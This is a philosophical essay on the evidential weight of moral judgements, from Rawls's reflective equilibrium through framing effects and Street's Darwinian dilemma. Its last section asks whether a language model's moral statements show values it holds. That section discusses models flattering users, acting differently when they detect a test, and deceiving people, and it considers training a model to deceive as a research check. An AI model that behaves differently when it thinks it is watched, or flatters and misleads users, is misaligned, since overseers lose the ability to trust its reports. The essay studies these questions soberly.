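In a 1951 article, Rawls described a competent moral judge as someone who is reasonably intelligent, knows how the world works and can sympathise with other people's interests. He also set conditions on her verdicts. She must not stand to gain or lose by them, and she must have looked into the facts and feel certain of her answer. She must not have reached it by consciously applying a principle, since it would then be useless as a test of that principle. The conflict of interests must also be real, which excludes judgements about hypothetical cases, including our verdict on Room 306.

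Rawls used a shorter list in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a considered judgement comes from someone with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. This list allows imagined cases, but it may exclude the passer-by's first judgement, because she has just seen children burning a cat and Rawls thought that people judge badly when they are upset. If she thinks about it again that evening and still believes that the children did wrong, Rawls can count the later judgement, though it is no longer an observation in Harman's sense.

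Rawls also set aside judgements that people make with little confidence, and this exclusion is harder to defend. The encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who feels some attraction to equality and liberty but isn't at all sure about them. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones most likely to correct the others.

### One round of adjustment

A Harvard handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), describes the simplest version of the method. You collect your initial moral judgements, keep only the considered ones, and propose principles that fit them.

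Suppose a medical student starts with the principle that we should always save five people even if one dies as a result. She is confident that the emergency doctor should save the five and that nobody may cut up the man in Room 306. She has nothing to gain from either judgement, so she keeps both and changes the principle to "Save as many as you can without killing anyone."

She then reads a case that the philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram will kill five people on the track unless he steers onto another, where he will kill one. The student thinks he may steer onto the other track, but her new principle forbids it. She tries a third principle, that we must not kill someone as a means of saving others, but may sometimes save people in a way that kills someone as a side effect. The surgeon needs the healthy man's body for his plan, but the tram driver could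 still save the five if the other track were empty. The third principle fits all three cases.

Foot describes another hospital case, in which doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they can't move. His death would be a side effect, so the student's principle seems to allow it. The student thinks the doctors must not do it, though she is less sure of this than about Room 306. She could change the principle again, perhaps so that people may redirect an existing danger but not create a new one. Or she could keep it and decide that her reluctance was a mistake. Either option would make her principle and her judgements agree.

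So one person can reach different equilibria from the same starting point. Rawls admitted this, and wrote in 1974 that the search for equilibrium is "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths. Harman has little reason to object, since he thinks moral judgements are evidence about the people who make them.

Rawls and his follower Norman Daniels preferred a more demanding version, *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which the student also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and background theories from philosophy and science. She might adopt the background theory that persons have a special status that forbids us to use them. Daniels requires such a theory to have some support apart from the judgements she designed the principle to fit. If she believes in the special status only because Room 306 horrifies her, that belief gives the principle no more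 support than her horror already did.

### Whether coherence can add credibility

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that people's initial confidence in their moral judgements matches how credible those judgements are. Someone could make all her beliefs fit together, and they could still be false.

Likelihood ratios make this more precise. Suppose that each of a person's judgements would have been just as likely whether or not it was true, and that none of them influenced the others. Each then has a ratio of 1, and so does their product, so their agreement is no evidence that they are true. But if each ratio is even slightly above 1, a large number of judgements that favour the same principle can be strong evidence for it. Coherence can therefore increase the judgements' credibility only if they have some to begin with. Baumberger and Brun's version of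 the method requires that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility apart from their coherence. This requirement answers Brandt only if we can say where that credibility comes from.

In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath described a man who is confident that morality requires us to kill people at random. He is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain, so this is a considered judgement by Rawls's standard. He adjusts his other beliefs until everything coheres. It is hard to accept that his belief about killing is now justified.

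Defenders of the method point out that the random killer has to consider all the arguments against random killing, and that most people who did so would change their minds, though he might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply that compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism. The scientist may follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and we don't blame scientific method for that. However, the creationist has to explain away fossils, which exist whatever he believes, whereas the random killer only has to explain away moral judgements he doesn't share.

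T. M. Scanlon claims less for the method. He says we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that he is justified in believing the result. This handles the case of the random killer, but it means that equilibrium isn't enough to justify anyone else's beliefs either. Kelly and McGrath considered using only judgements that are already justified. Most defenders of the method reject this restriction because they want to decide which judgements are justified in light of all the relevant theories. Peter Singer complains that such a method is "close to vacuous", since its supporters can accept any criticism as one more thing to take into account.

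### Judgements as noisy data

Beckstead (2013) suggests estimating how much error moral judgements contain and fitting principles to them with that error in mind. He compares the judgements to a scientist's readings, which differ from the true values for reasons such as a faulty scale or a survey participant's bad memory. The scientist wants a curve that predicts the true values, but a curve that passes through every reading will usually reproduce the errors and predict badly. Statisticians call this overfitting.

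We can see this in an invented example. Suppose that a certain kind of act has exactly 2 points of badness for each person it injures. Someone who doesn't know this rates acts that injure one, two, three and four people, and each of her ratings is wrong by half a point. The straight line that fits them best is *y* = 0.5 + 1.8*x*, where *x* is the number of people injured. A more complicated curve fits all four ratings perfectly:

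$$y = 2.5 + (x-1) + (x-1)(x-2) - \tfrac{2}{3}(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

| People injured | True badness | Her rating | Straight line | Exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 10 | none | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 12 | none | 11.3 | −12.5 |

The exact curve implies that injuring five people is no worse than injuring one, and that injuring six is a good deed. The straight line doesn't match any of the four ratings exactly, but it comes close to the truth about the new cases.

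A philosopher overfits if she adds a clause to her principle for every case that bothers her, as the medical student may have started to do. Real cases have many relevant features, such as total well-being or equality, so Beckstead imagines an axis for each feature and another for the value of the outcome. He insists that the analysis of curve-fitting applies literally to moral philosophy.

If he is right, a clash with one judgement is weaker evidence against a principle than Harman's example suggests. If the surgeon must not operate, the principle of always saving the greater number is still false. But if our judgements contain errors, even the true principle will clash with some of them. Beckstead therefore recommends looking at whole classes of judgements that a theory gets right or wrong, and warns against rejecting it over a few counterexamples.

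Errors that everyone shares are more serious than random ones. If everybody underrates harm to distant strangers by half, collecting more ratings won't help, because the best curve through them will underrate it too. To correct the ratings, we need a hypothesis about what produced them. Beckstead cites three kinds of evidence that moral judgements contain widespread errors: the appalling practices that past societies accepted, psychologists' findings about bias, and the contradictions among our own deepest convictions. (The first kind assumes that our judgements are better than our ancestors', which a sceptic wouldn't grant.)

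The comparison is weakest on simplicity. Scientists can check whether simple curves have predicted later readings better than complicated ones. Nobody has a list of true moral values to check against, so it isn't clear why we should expect the moral truth to be simple. Beckstead also considers judgements about general principles to be as unreliable as judgements about cases, so a utilitarian can't point to errors in judgements about cases and then rely on how obvious his own principle seems. Beckstead's own conclusion, that shaping the far future matters more than almost anything else, is unpopular, and he acknowledges that he needs to explain how people could be so wrong about it. These problems don't refute his approach, but a lot depends on how large the errors in moral judgements are.

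### Framing and order effects

Psychologists have measured one source of error by changing details that should make no moral difference. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% of participants chose the first. The researchers told another group that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

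Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether professional philosophers do better. In their 2012 study, philosophers, other academics and non-academics judged pairs of cases in different orders. In one pair, you can save five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by switching it to a side track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. People who see the footbridge case first tend to judge the switch more harshly. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as anyone else's, and it also changed which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because a philosopher could settle on a principle partly because of the order in which she read the examples.

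In a second study, in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a version of the disease problem and made some participants wait and think about other ways of describing the case. The philosophers still showed both kinds of effect, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. In 2022, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann reported that expert ethicists showed some of the five biases they tested for, but did slightly better than lay people in some cases.

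A framing effect can be real without changing most people's answers. In the disease experiment, the share choosing the first programme fell by 50 percentage points, so at least half of the participants would have answered differently with the other wording. In 2016, Joanna Demaree-Cotton applied this kind of reasoning to published experiments on moral judgement and estimated that, on average, the framing made no difference to about 80% of the judgements. The true share may be lower, because some people may change their answers in opposite directions, and comparing the groups' totals would hide that. A judgement that stays the same under both wordings may also be wrong for some other reason.

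Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that moral intuitions need independent support because of framing effects. He and several colleagues later pooled 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, that described moral choices in terms of either gains or losses. In 2021 they reported an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations in experiments that compared separate groups. The average fell to 0.22 when they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, which is a small effect, though some of the experiments found large ones.

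People may also fail to notice what is affecting them, which makes Rawls's conditions difficult to apply. Doris and Stich (2012), in *As a Matter of Fact*, describe an experiment in which 80% of people helped an apparently injured man who had dropped some books, but only 15% did so when a power lawnmower was running nearby. In another, 88% of people who had just found a dime helped a woman pick up her papers, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. But the researchers measured helping, and a man who walks past may still think he ought to stop. The dime result is also doubtful, because Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy found no such effect when they repeated the experiment in 1974.

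### Brain scans and the footbridge

A judgement that stays the same under every wording can still have a bad source. In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues studied the sources of moral judgements by scanning people's brains while they judged 60 dilemmas, running the experiment twice with nine people each time. In "personal" moral dilemmas like the footbridge, someone would seriously injure a particular person, and not just by deflecting an existing threat. Brain areas that earlier researchers had linked to emotion were more active during these dilemmas than during impersonal ones like the switch, and areas linked to working memory were less active. People also took longer to approve of personal harm than to condemn it, as if they first had to overcome an emotional reaction.

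Singer used these results to argue against trusting our judgement about the footbridge case. People have always been able to push one another to their deaths, but nobody could kill by diverting a trolley until a century or two ago. He thinks this explains why pushing horrifies us more, but that how long a way of killing has existed is morally irrelevant. He would presumably say something similar about surgery in Room 306.

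The findings on response times have not held up well. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed them in 2009 and found that a few unusual dilemmas caused the difference. A related result from Greene's later work has held up better. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues reported replicating it in 45 countries. They found that people from every group of cultures were less willing to approve of a sacrifice if the killer used his own physical force on the victim.

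Selim Berker argued in 2009 that the brain scans add no real support to Greene's and Singer's case against these judgements. To discount the verdict on the footbridge, we need to know that our emotions are responding to something morally irrelevant. A scan can't show that pushing a man is morally the same as killing him with a switch. We have to judge that ourselves, probably by relying on intuition.

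Greene has replied that psychologists can at least discover what we are responding to. Suppose they find that jurors give harsher verdicts to defendants of one race. We need a moral premise to conclude that the jurors are judging wrongly, but everyone in the argument accepts that premise, and the jurors may not have known that race was affecting them. This is a good answer where people already agree about what is irrelevant, but it is much less useful for the footbridge case, because many people think that using a man's body to stop a trolley is what makes the act wrong.

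### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Singer distrusts only some of the judgements that evolution has influenced. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks what follows if it has influenced nearly all of them. Her target is realism about value in general, which includes moral realism. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative judgements.
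2. Either this influence has some relation to the independent evaluative truths or it has none.
3. If it has none, most of our evaluative judgements are probably off track.
4. If it has some, the relation must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists can't give a satisfactory account of how our values are related to evolution.

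Street supports the first premise by comparing judgements that are common across cultures with their opposites. People nearly everywhere think that they have more duty to help their own children than to help strangers, and that they have reason to repay kindness. We can easily imagine creatures who think they should harm anyone who helps them, but such creatures would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks people inherited more basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than the judgements themselves, and that culture and reasoning have shaped these tendencies ever since. She admits that her evolutionary story is speculative, and presents her argument as showing what follows if it is roughly right.

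To support the third premise, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He could arrive, but only by luck. The fourth premise depends on a rival explanation, that parents who felt they ought to feed their children had more surviving children, whether or not it was true that they ought to. She thinks this explanation is simpler and clearer than one in which our ancestors benefited from perceiving moral truths.

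Harman's argument would work even if the passer-by's upbringing had given her only correct opinions, but Street's depends on what kind of cause shaped our judgements. Selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever attitudes left the most descendants, and if those attitudes were mistaken, it pushed them away from the moral truth. This gives us a positive reason to distrust our judgements, so a realist who has rejected Harman's explanatory requirement still has to answer Street. Street herself finds it implausible that most of our judgements are wrong, and thinks we should give up realism rather than the judgements. If what is valuable depends on what we value, we don't need luck to explain why we value many of the right things.

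### Replies to Street

Some realists defend the explanation that Street rejects in her fourth premise. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail, so our ancestors' moral attitudes may have tracked moral facts. To make this convincing, a realist would have to explain how grasping a moral fact helped anyone survive, beyond the benefit of having the useful attitude. Moral naturalists have the best chance of doing so. If wrongness partly consists in damaging cooperation, for instance, then noticing it would have helped our ancestors survive.

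Another response, which the handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes as common, is that Street's argument proves too much. Evolution presumably also shaped our sense of what counts as a good reason to *believe* something. If the argument shows that reasons for action depend on our attitudes, it should show the same about reasons for belief, and many philosophers find that absurd. Street has since accepted this consequence, so the objection will only persuade people who are more confident than she is that reasons for belief don't depend on our attitudes.

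Defenders of the third-factor reply accept that selection didn't track moral truth, and explain the match between our values and the truth by something connected to both. Enoch's version starts from the claim that survival is usually good. Selection favoured creatures who valued survival because they tried harder to survive. If survival is good, these creatures came to have a true belief, even though its truth didn't cause them to have it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues similarly from the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has led us to some true judgements about value. If it is false, we are badly mistaken, and a realist should accept that result. He concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

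Both versions use a moral claim to defend our moral claims. Darwin wrote that if people lived as hive-bees do, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A philosopher among them could give Street the same form of reply as Enoch's, saying that killing brothers is good and that selection had fortunately led her people to believe it. Enoch's supporters can answer that we also have to use our eyes to check whether our eyes are reliable. But that check can reveal that our eyes are unreliable, as when people reach for an object and miss it, whereas it seems that any coherent set of values would pass the third-factor test, probably including those of Kelly and McGrath's random killer.

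Clarke-Doane has a reply that doesn't rely on any particular moral claim. According to a principle he calls modal security, if learning about evolution doesn't give us direct evidence that our moral beliefs are false, it can undermine them only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both *sensitive* and *safe*. A belief is sensitive if we wouldn't have held it had it been false. It is safe if we couldn't easily have had a false belief about the matter. If basic moral truths are necessary truths, they couldn't have been false, so our beliefs in them are trivially sensitive. If selection was bound to give creatures like us roughly the values we have, we couldn't easily have had different ones, so our beliefs are safe as long as they are true. Oddly, a stronger evolutionary explanation would then make our moral beliefs more secure.

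This usefully requires debunkers to say exactly what is wrong with our beliefs, but it may protect too many beliefs from debunking. Suppose a machine can print only one sentence, a difficult theorem about prime numbers, and nobody could easily have built it differently. A man believes the theorem because he read the print-out. The theorem is true, and a mathematical truth couldn't have been false, so his belief is sensitive and safe. But when he learns that the machine would have printed the sentence regardless of any facts about primes, he seems to lose his reason for believing it.

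### When agreement between judges adds evidence

Nagel took moral agreement as a sign that people perceive reasons. Street used agreement across cultures as evidence that natural selection shaped our values. How far agreement supports the values themselves depends on whether people arrived at them independently.

Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of condemning an act if it is wrong and a 40% chance if it isn't. Her condemnation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence. If ten such judges independently condemn the act, their combined ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If nine of them copied the first, the combined ratio is still 1.5. The judges are independent in this sense if, given whether the act is wrong, one judge's verdict doesn't change the probability of another's.

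Usually we don't know whether the judges were independent. Let *s* be the probability that all ten got their verdict from a single source that is as reliable as one judge. The ratio for a unanimous condemnation is then

$$\frac{0.6s + 0.6^{10}(1-s)}{0.4s + 0.4^{10}(1-s)}$$

This is 58 when *s* is zero, but drops to about 1.8 with even a 5% chance of a shared source. Ten independent judges who are each right only 60% of the time would all condemn a wrong act in just 0.6% of cases. So when ten judges this unreliable are unanimous, they quite likely weren't independent.

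Judgements that share a source can all be right without being independent evidence. If ten people copy their answers from an accurate table, the last nine tell us nothing we couldn't have learned from the first. Ten pupils of one teacher, or ten language models trained on much the same human text, can easily be mistaken for ten separate witnesses. Philosophers may be in this position too, since they read the same examples and have spent years with the same theories. The political theorist Alice Baderin has proposed testing principles against the public's judgements about cases, partly because those judgements don't already depend on philosophers' principles.

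In *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) reports McGrath's working hypothesis that we can get moral knowledge in all the ways we get ordinary empirical knowledge, and that the same things can go wrong. If so, we should treat people who agree about a moral question much as we treat witnesses who agree about an accident. Asking many people helps if their errors are random. For example, order effects will largely cancel out if half the participants see the footbridge case first and half see the switch case first. Asking more people doesn't remove a bias they all share.

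Agreement on a moral judgement is the best evidence when the bias we suspect would have led people to a different answer. Natural selection would have led people to care for their own children whatever the moral truth was, so it isn't much evidence that nearly everyone thinks they should. The evidence is stronger when a slave owner, whose upbringing and income both favour slavery, concludes that it is wrong, and when people from other traditions reach the same conclusion independently. If people everywhere condemn the operation in Room 306, they may all have inherited the same reluctance to cut into a healthy man. Asking another million of them would add very little evidence, but we would learn much more if people who felt no such reluctance condemned the operation too.

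## What an AI system's moral verdict could be evidence of

If a million people condemn the operation in Room 306, Harman would say we have at least learned something about those people, because their moral sensibilities help explain their verdicts. Hardly anyone doubts this, so he didn't need to argue for it.

The claim that a language model's moral verdict reflects a value it holds needs an argument. If a chatbot answers that the surgeon in Room 306 must not operate, its training may have given it only a tendency to produce that sentence in reply to that question. By Harman's test, the answer is evidence that the model holds the corresponding value only if holding that value is part of the best explanation of why the model gave the answer.

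Harman's explanatory requirement is most plausible for claims about how physical systems work. The claim that a model has a certain disposition is of this kind, much like the claim that there is a mouse in the wall. The objections to the requirement are therefore not much use here, since they concern claims about what we ought to do, which Nagel and Enoch argued don't have to explain anything.

### Stated, revealed and held values

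If a model tells a user that it would never deceive her, honesty is one of its stated values. Suppose a clothes shop uses the same model to advise customers and instructs it to sell as many expensive coats as possible. A customer asks whether there is a cheaper coat that is just as warm, and the shop has one. If the model mentions the cheaper coat in nearly all such conversations, the priority that best fits its choices is honesty over sales, so honesty is also one of its revealed values.

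A held value is a stable disposition that guides what the model does across situations. A model that holds honesty as a value will mention the cheaper coat, report a failed test when it writes software, and point out an awkward clause when it summarises a contract, even if nobody is likely to check. We see only a sample of a model's choices, so the claim that it holds a value goes beyond what we have observed. Perhaps it mentioned the coat only because its instructions included the shop's catalogue and repeating it was the easiest reply.

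A model that values honesty could also say it would deceive people if the user had asked it to play a swindler. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several studies that found that stated and revealed values often differ.

### What holding a value could be

Some philosophers, whom Dung and Thormann (2026) call inflationists, think that mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. They disagree about what it takes to have a mental state, and so about what it would take for a model to hold a value.

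Interpretationists have the least demanding view. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). Nothing inside the system has to correspond to each desire, and the system doesn't have to be conscious. On this view, the model in the shop values honesty if "it wants to avoid misleading people" is a good explanation of its behaviour with coats, software and contracts taken together.

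Such an explanation works only if the behaviour is stable enough to have a pattern. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews studies in which models' answers to value questionnaires changed with the language of the question, the order of the questions and the answer options. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by having 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. They found preferences consistent enough to fit a mathematical model of utility, and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation.

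In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes a harder test that he and his colleagues then gave these preferences. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, each clearly better than the last. (An invented example would be curing ten people, then twenty, and so on.) They had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences should choose better versions more often. A model with no training as an assistant scored about 10% for coherence, and the best models scored between 70% and 80%. They did worse on subjects further from their alignment training, the stage in which developers try to instil good behaviour. So an interpretationist could reasonably credit a model with some values on familiar subjects and none on unfamiliar ones. Lazar warns that these forced choices may not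 match what the models would do in practice.

Representationalists think that a belief or desire is an internal state that represents something and helps to cause what the system does, rather than only a pattern in its behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have internal representations. One of their examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

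A probe might similarly find a state that represents whether a reply would mislead the user. To show that the model values honesty, the state would also have to steer it away from misleading replies, because a good liar has to keep track of what would mislead people too. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method that classifies an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by its function, but expresses doubt that researchers can apply it just by inspecting a model's internals. Goldstein and Levinstein think models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that desires require, but they don't find the evidence decisive.

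Other philosophers think that a system can't have values unless it understands or cares about something. Currie, in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, denies that the chatbot has emotions or beliefs and desires of the human kind. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that people answer questions because they want something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a sentence has literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that produces the words "I would not deceive you" hasn't stated anything.

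A model's words could be evidence of its dispositions even if the model doesn't understand them, just as smoke is evidence of fire without meaning anything in the way a sentence does. A shop that wants to know whether the model will tell customers about the cheaper coat only needs to know about those dispositions. Whether the model understands its words does matter to someone who wants to know if it deserves praise for its honesty.

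### Whether models try harder for what they prefer

People who care about an outcome usually work harder to bring it about. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment based on this idea. The researchers first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes to find out which they preferred. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as a persuasive essay or a translation from Chinese, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. The outcome was from either the top or the bottom third of the model's preferences. Three other models judged the texts.

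In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), no model wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when the prize was an outcome it had preferred. The models were able to write better, since they did when the researchers told them to try harder. They also did worse when the prize was something harmful, such as research into biological weapons. The paper concludes that a model's choices between pairs of outcomes don't reveal desires that motivate it in the way desires motivate an animal.

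A conscientious translator might behave similarly. She would do equally good work for a panda charity and a hospital but worse work for a weapons laboratory, and we wouldn't conclude that she cares about nothing. But this comparison makes it harder to explain why the prospect of saving 1,000 lives led to no better work than having no prize at all. One reader suggested that the models could probably tell that the sponsor was fictitious. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of story and still affected the models' work.

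Other experiments did find a connection. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. The models tended to keep trying longer for recipients they had rated higher. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks, and the ratings predicted which of two tasks they would later choose. The writing competition study suggests that such a rating may be a forecast of how well the model will do the task. That could explain the choice of tasks, but it explains the money transfers less well, since sending money to one recipient is no easier than sending it to another.

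### Other explanations of the same answer

When a chatbot says it would never deceive anyone, people naturally hear a speaker with a conscience. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this tendency linguistic pareidolia, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They add that the impression can be mistaken but is not always. To find out whether it is mistaken in a particular case, we have to compare it with other explanations of the answer.

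The model may be reproducing human text without having the disposition that the text expresses. Lederman and Mahowald discuss the view that language models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding anything. On this view, even a new sentence gets its meaning from the human sentences it derives from. People have often written "I would never lie to you", and philosophers have written about transplant cases for decades. Learning from this text doesn't by itself count against a model's holding the value, since the passer-by also learned her morality from other people.

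We can test this with unfamiliar cases, especially ones where the familiar words suggest the wrong answer. One is the version of Room 306 in which the healthy man has already died and left his organs to the hospital. The story still contains a surgeon, five dying patients and a body to cut up, so a model that only reproduced discussions of transplant cases might still object. To test honesty, we could ask the model, without using words like "lie" or "deceive", to draw a chart that is accurate in every detail but will mislead most readers.

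An AI system's moral verdict may also be a phrase that developers rewarded. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained models in 15 values, including honesty, empathy and deception. They took pairs of replies to the same request, kept the pairs in which only one reply expressed the chosen value, and trained the models to favour that reply. Since they define a value as a trait that a model can express in text, a model could do well on their main measure just by using the right words. But training in positive values also made the models safer when users made dangerous requests, so it affected more than vocabulary. Training in any of the values, even honesty, made the models more flattering. Researchers can distinguish a held value from a rewarded phrase by checking whether the model acts on the value in tasks that the training didn't cover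 and where the phrase doesn't help, such as reporting a failed software test.

A third possibility is that the value belongs to a character the model is playing. A language model can write as an honest person or a swindler, and although it usually answers as a helpful assistant, a user or a company can assign it another role. "I would not deceive you" might then be true of the assistant character, as an actor's line can be true of the person he plays. To test this, we could give the model a different role, such as an impatient clerk or a pirate, without mentioning honesty, and see whether it still tells customers about the cheaper coat. If the honesty disappears, it belonged to the assistant character. This may not matter to a shop that only uses the assistant.

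A model's moral verdict may reflect a tendency to agree with the user. "You'd never lie to me, would you?" invites the answer no. To test for this tendency, another user could ask the same question after remarking that she admires people who know when to bend the truth. She should give no argument for that view, because a model that values honesty might reasonably change its answer about a difficult case when given a good reason. If the remark alone changes the verdict, a tendency to agree explains the verdict better than honesty does.

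Finally, the model may have picked up signs that someone is testing it. The people who ask a chatbot whether it would deceive people are mostly researchers, so a model could learn to give the answers that researchers like. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, from If Anyone Builds It, warns against treating what a chatbot says as what it prefers. Chadwick dealt with a similar problem by blocking the particles without telling the assistants. Researchers can compare what a model does with and without the signs of a test. If the model holds the value it states, it should act the same way in both cases. But researchers will find it hard to be sure they have removed every sign, since a model may respond to clues they never noticed.

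Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model may value honesty and also have learned a phrase about it. The learned phrase makes the model's answer weaker evidence that it values honesty, because the model would have given the same answer without valuing honesty.

### How much the answer is worth

We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a certain model holds honesty. A model that holds it answers "I would not deceive you" with probability 0.99. Because of the other explanations, a model that doesn't hold it gives the same answer with probability 0.95. After we hear the answer, the probability that the model holds the value is

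$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.50}{0.99 \times 0.50 + 0.95 \times 0.50} \approx 0.51$$

The likelihood ratio is only about 1.04, so we have learned almost nothing.

Now suppose the model gives the only other possible answer, that it *would* deceive the user. A model that values honesty gives this answer with probability 0.01, and one that doesn't gives it with probability 0.05. The admission is therefore five times as likely from a model that doesn't value honesty, and the probability that this model does falls from 50% to about 17%. The admission is rare because training discouraged it in both kinds of model, but it is especially rare in models that value honesty. We trust a witness's statement against his own interest for a similar reason.

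Some admissions are much weaker evidence. If a user asks a model to drop its mask and reveal its true self, the model may imitate the many stories in which a machine confesses to plotting against people. The two probabilities might then be 0.40 and 0.44, and the admission would lower the probability only from 50% to about 48%.

Asking the same question a hundred times may not help either. Suppose the answers are independent, and the chance of an admission each time is 5% for a model without the value and 1% for a model with it. A hundred denials in a row would then have a likelihood ratio of about 62. But the figure of 0.95 could instead mean that 95 in every 100 models without the value give the denial every time. If 99 in every 100 models with the value also give it every time, the ratio stays at 1.04 however often we ask. We would expect something more like this second case if training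 had firmly fixed the phrase.

The 0.95 is the least well supported figure in the example, because it depends on how models without the value answer, and somebody has to find that out. Developers can test this by training a model to deceive people and then asking it whether it would. This makes the question about a model's values easier to test than Harman's question about moral facts, since nobody can remove an act's wrongness in the same way. The test is still imperfect, because a model trained to lie may not answer like one that became dishonest by accident.

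### Moral competence and correct answers

Much of the recent research is about whether models are good at moral reasoning, which is slightly different from what they value. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. A model might imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which the paper calls the facsimile problem.

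The philosopher Joshua May, one of the team, explained their proposals to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. They recommend that researchers write new questions that can't have appeared in a model's training data, and ask each one in several wordings and formats. The team mentions a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. They also recommend varying the details of a case to test whether a model changes its verdict only when it should. For example, lying to your wife may be acceptable if you are planning a surprise party for her, but the day of the week should make no difference to the verdict. Better questions won't solve the team's remaining problem, which is that moral standards differ between cultures.

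Most existing tests weren't designed to do this. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated models' ethical competence. All but one tested verdicts, 52 compared them with reference answers, and only 33 asked for justifications. Sixty-six used fixed cases, which newer models may have seen during training. Nearly all the papers also picked out the morally relevant facts in advance, although finding those facts is much of moral judgement.

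Lazar nevertheless thinks that models' moral reasoning deserves more credit than it usually gets. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated analyses of moral cases without knowing who had written them. They rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the human ones. The models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail, but Lazar reports that such distractions made little difference in a later study with 1,000 cases.

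Lazar also disputes the results of a large test introduced in *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026). Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for moral cases, and the best models scored between 60% and 70%. Lazar objects that nobody knows how well a person would have scored. When he and a colleague asked models to write the criteria and compared these with the philosophers', the models scored up to 89%. He concludes that researchers have solved, or can solve, the problem of getting models to reason well about a single written case.

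May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He and Lazar disagree partly because they look for different things. A high score on marking criteria shows that a model can write a good moral argument, but May wants to know whether the considerations in the argument produced the verdict. Lazar himself says current models can easily make up a justification for any side of a problem.

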